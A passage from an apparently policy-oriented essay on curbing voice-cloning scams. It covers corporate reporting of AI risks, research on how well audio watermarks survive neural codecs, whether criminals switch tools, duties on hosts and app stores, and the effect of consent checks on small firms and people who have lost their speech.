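Reputation also depends on outsiders knowing what a company does. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900 for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the largest 100, 29% acknowledged fraud and scams involving AI. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 11%, plus or minus about five percentage points. Although 71 of the largest 100 reported at least one measure against AI risks, they rarely gave enough detail to show which risk it addressed.

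These percentages don't measure safeguards, because a company can fight fraud without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. The fraud category again includes plagiarism and sexual images, and the sample excludes unlisted companies, including many specialist cloning firms. The study is more useful as a guide to what a reporting law should require. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. Reporting might have a similar effect on cloning services if they report something comparable, such as how many test clones their checks stopped.

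### How well do watermarks last?

Audio watermarks, which are patterns that software can detect but listeners barely notice, could raise the tracing rate. ElevenLabs says it also attaches a signed provenance record that identifies where a file came from. That record is lost when someone plays the sound down a phone line. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the sound.

That chance depends on what the criminal does to the recording. *SoK* (2025) rebuilt nine watermarking systems and tested them against signal changes, physical distortions and AI processing. None withstood every test. The paper also introduced eight new attacks that worked very well against all nine systems.

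More recent tests suggest that neural codecs, AI programs that compress speech into a short code and then rebuild it, threaten watermarks more than ordinary processing does. The rebuilt voice can sound much the same even though the watermark is gone. In *NeuMark* (2026), established watermarks did well against ordinary processing but deteriorated badly after a neural codec. The paper's own design survived better, though changes of speed remained difficult for every method, and one codec with extremely high compression badly damaged the marks. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) got promising results by training a watermark against two codecs. The watermark also survived other codecs that were not used in training.

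Watermarks are improving, but a determined criminal can probably still remove one. Many criminals won't bother, and if a watermark traced even a fifth of scams, the developer in the example would be well past the 13% at which its consent check pays. Juvela's system is also limited because its "zero-bit" watermark signals only that it is present. It carries no number to identify a customer, so investigators would need the company's records to find the account.

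They would also need a recording of the call, which the mother probably doesn't have, because a live call normally leaves no file as a voice message does. Police could instead ask every cloning service whether a customer had uploaded the daughter's voice, but the services could answer only if they kept voice data. *Alania-2*'s developers store no numerical voiceprints and delete uploaded recordings seven days after training. This protects honest customers' privacy but also makes a criminal harder to find.

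### Would criminals just switch tools?

Critics of consent checks on commercial services usually object that criminals can move to free software or a foreign company. Security researchers at NCC Group found in September 2025 that people with limited skill and money could set up real-time cloning. Brookman replies that scammers overwhelmingly use commercially available tools, many of them free or cheap, and rarely build their own. This may be true, but his examples come largely from cases where journalists or investigators learned something about the tool, and they are more likely to identify a well-known service than a program on a private laptop.

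Nobody seems to have measured how many criminals switch when a cloning service adds a check. Sharma and colleagues cite prices of $300 to $20,000 a minute for high-quality synthetic media on underground markets, which suggests that some criminals would rather pay than do the work themselves. At $300 a minute, a criminal could still profit from defrauding the mother, but he would have to pay before knowing whether she would believe him. At $20,000 a minute, he would lose money.

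Lawmakers could also put duties on the businesses through which people find impersonation tools. Brookman points out that a Google search for "voice impersonation tools" returned several products, some in paid advertisements. Search engines could refuse those advertisements, app stores could require a working consent check, and sites that host models could refuse ones with no safeguards. These businesses are easier to find than an anonymous programmer, and they can exclude a foreign service that ignores British or American courts.

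Hosting duties work best before a model spreads. In September 2025 Microsoft took down the code for VibeVoice, an open speech model it had released the month before, because people were using it in ways Microsoft had not intended. Copies that others had already made stayed online. Hosting duties would also affect researchers, who use open models to build the detectors and watermarks that defenders need. A host could ask for a name and a reason before a download, but a single dishonest user could still share the model again.

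### Small developers and honest users

A fixed penalty is harder on small companies. The £100,000 a year in the earlier example is trivial to a large company but could close one with a few staff. Escrow has the same disadvantage because it ties up money that a new company needs. Regulators could scale penalties and deposits to revenue, and a shared consent-checking service would spare each company from building its own. Regulators should be more cautious about exempting small companies, since a criminal can use a tiny service as easily as a big one.

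Consent checks can also shut out people with good reason to clone a voice. Someone who has lost their speech to illness may want a clone made from old recordings but can't read out a new sentence to prove consent. A strict rule would need to allow another form of proof, perhaps through a speech therapist. Consumer Reports suggests that companies consider supervising cloning themselves instead of offering a do-it-yourself product. That would suit these cases but cost more per voice.

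Many other uses don't require cloning a particular person's voice. Speechify's founder started the company to help with his own dyslexia, and a ready-made voice can read a book aloud as well as a cloned one. Some people who benefit from speech technology also want safeguards. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people helped design a text-to-speech system, participants worried about how companies would store and use cloned voices. They suggested explicit consent, disclosure when a voice is synthetic, and ways to hold people accountable for misuse.
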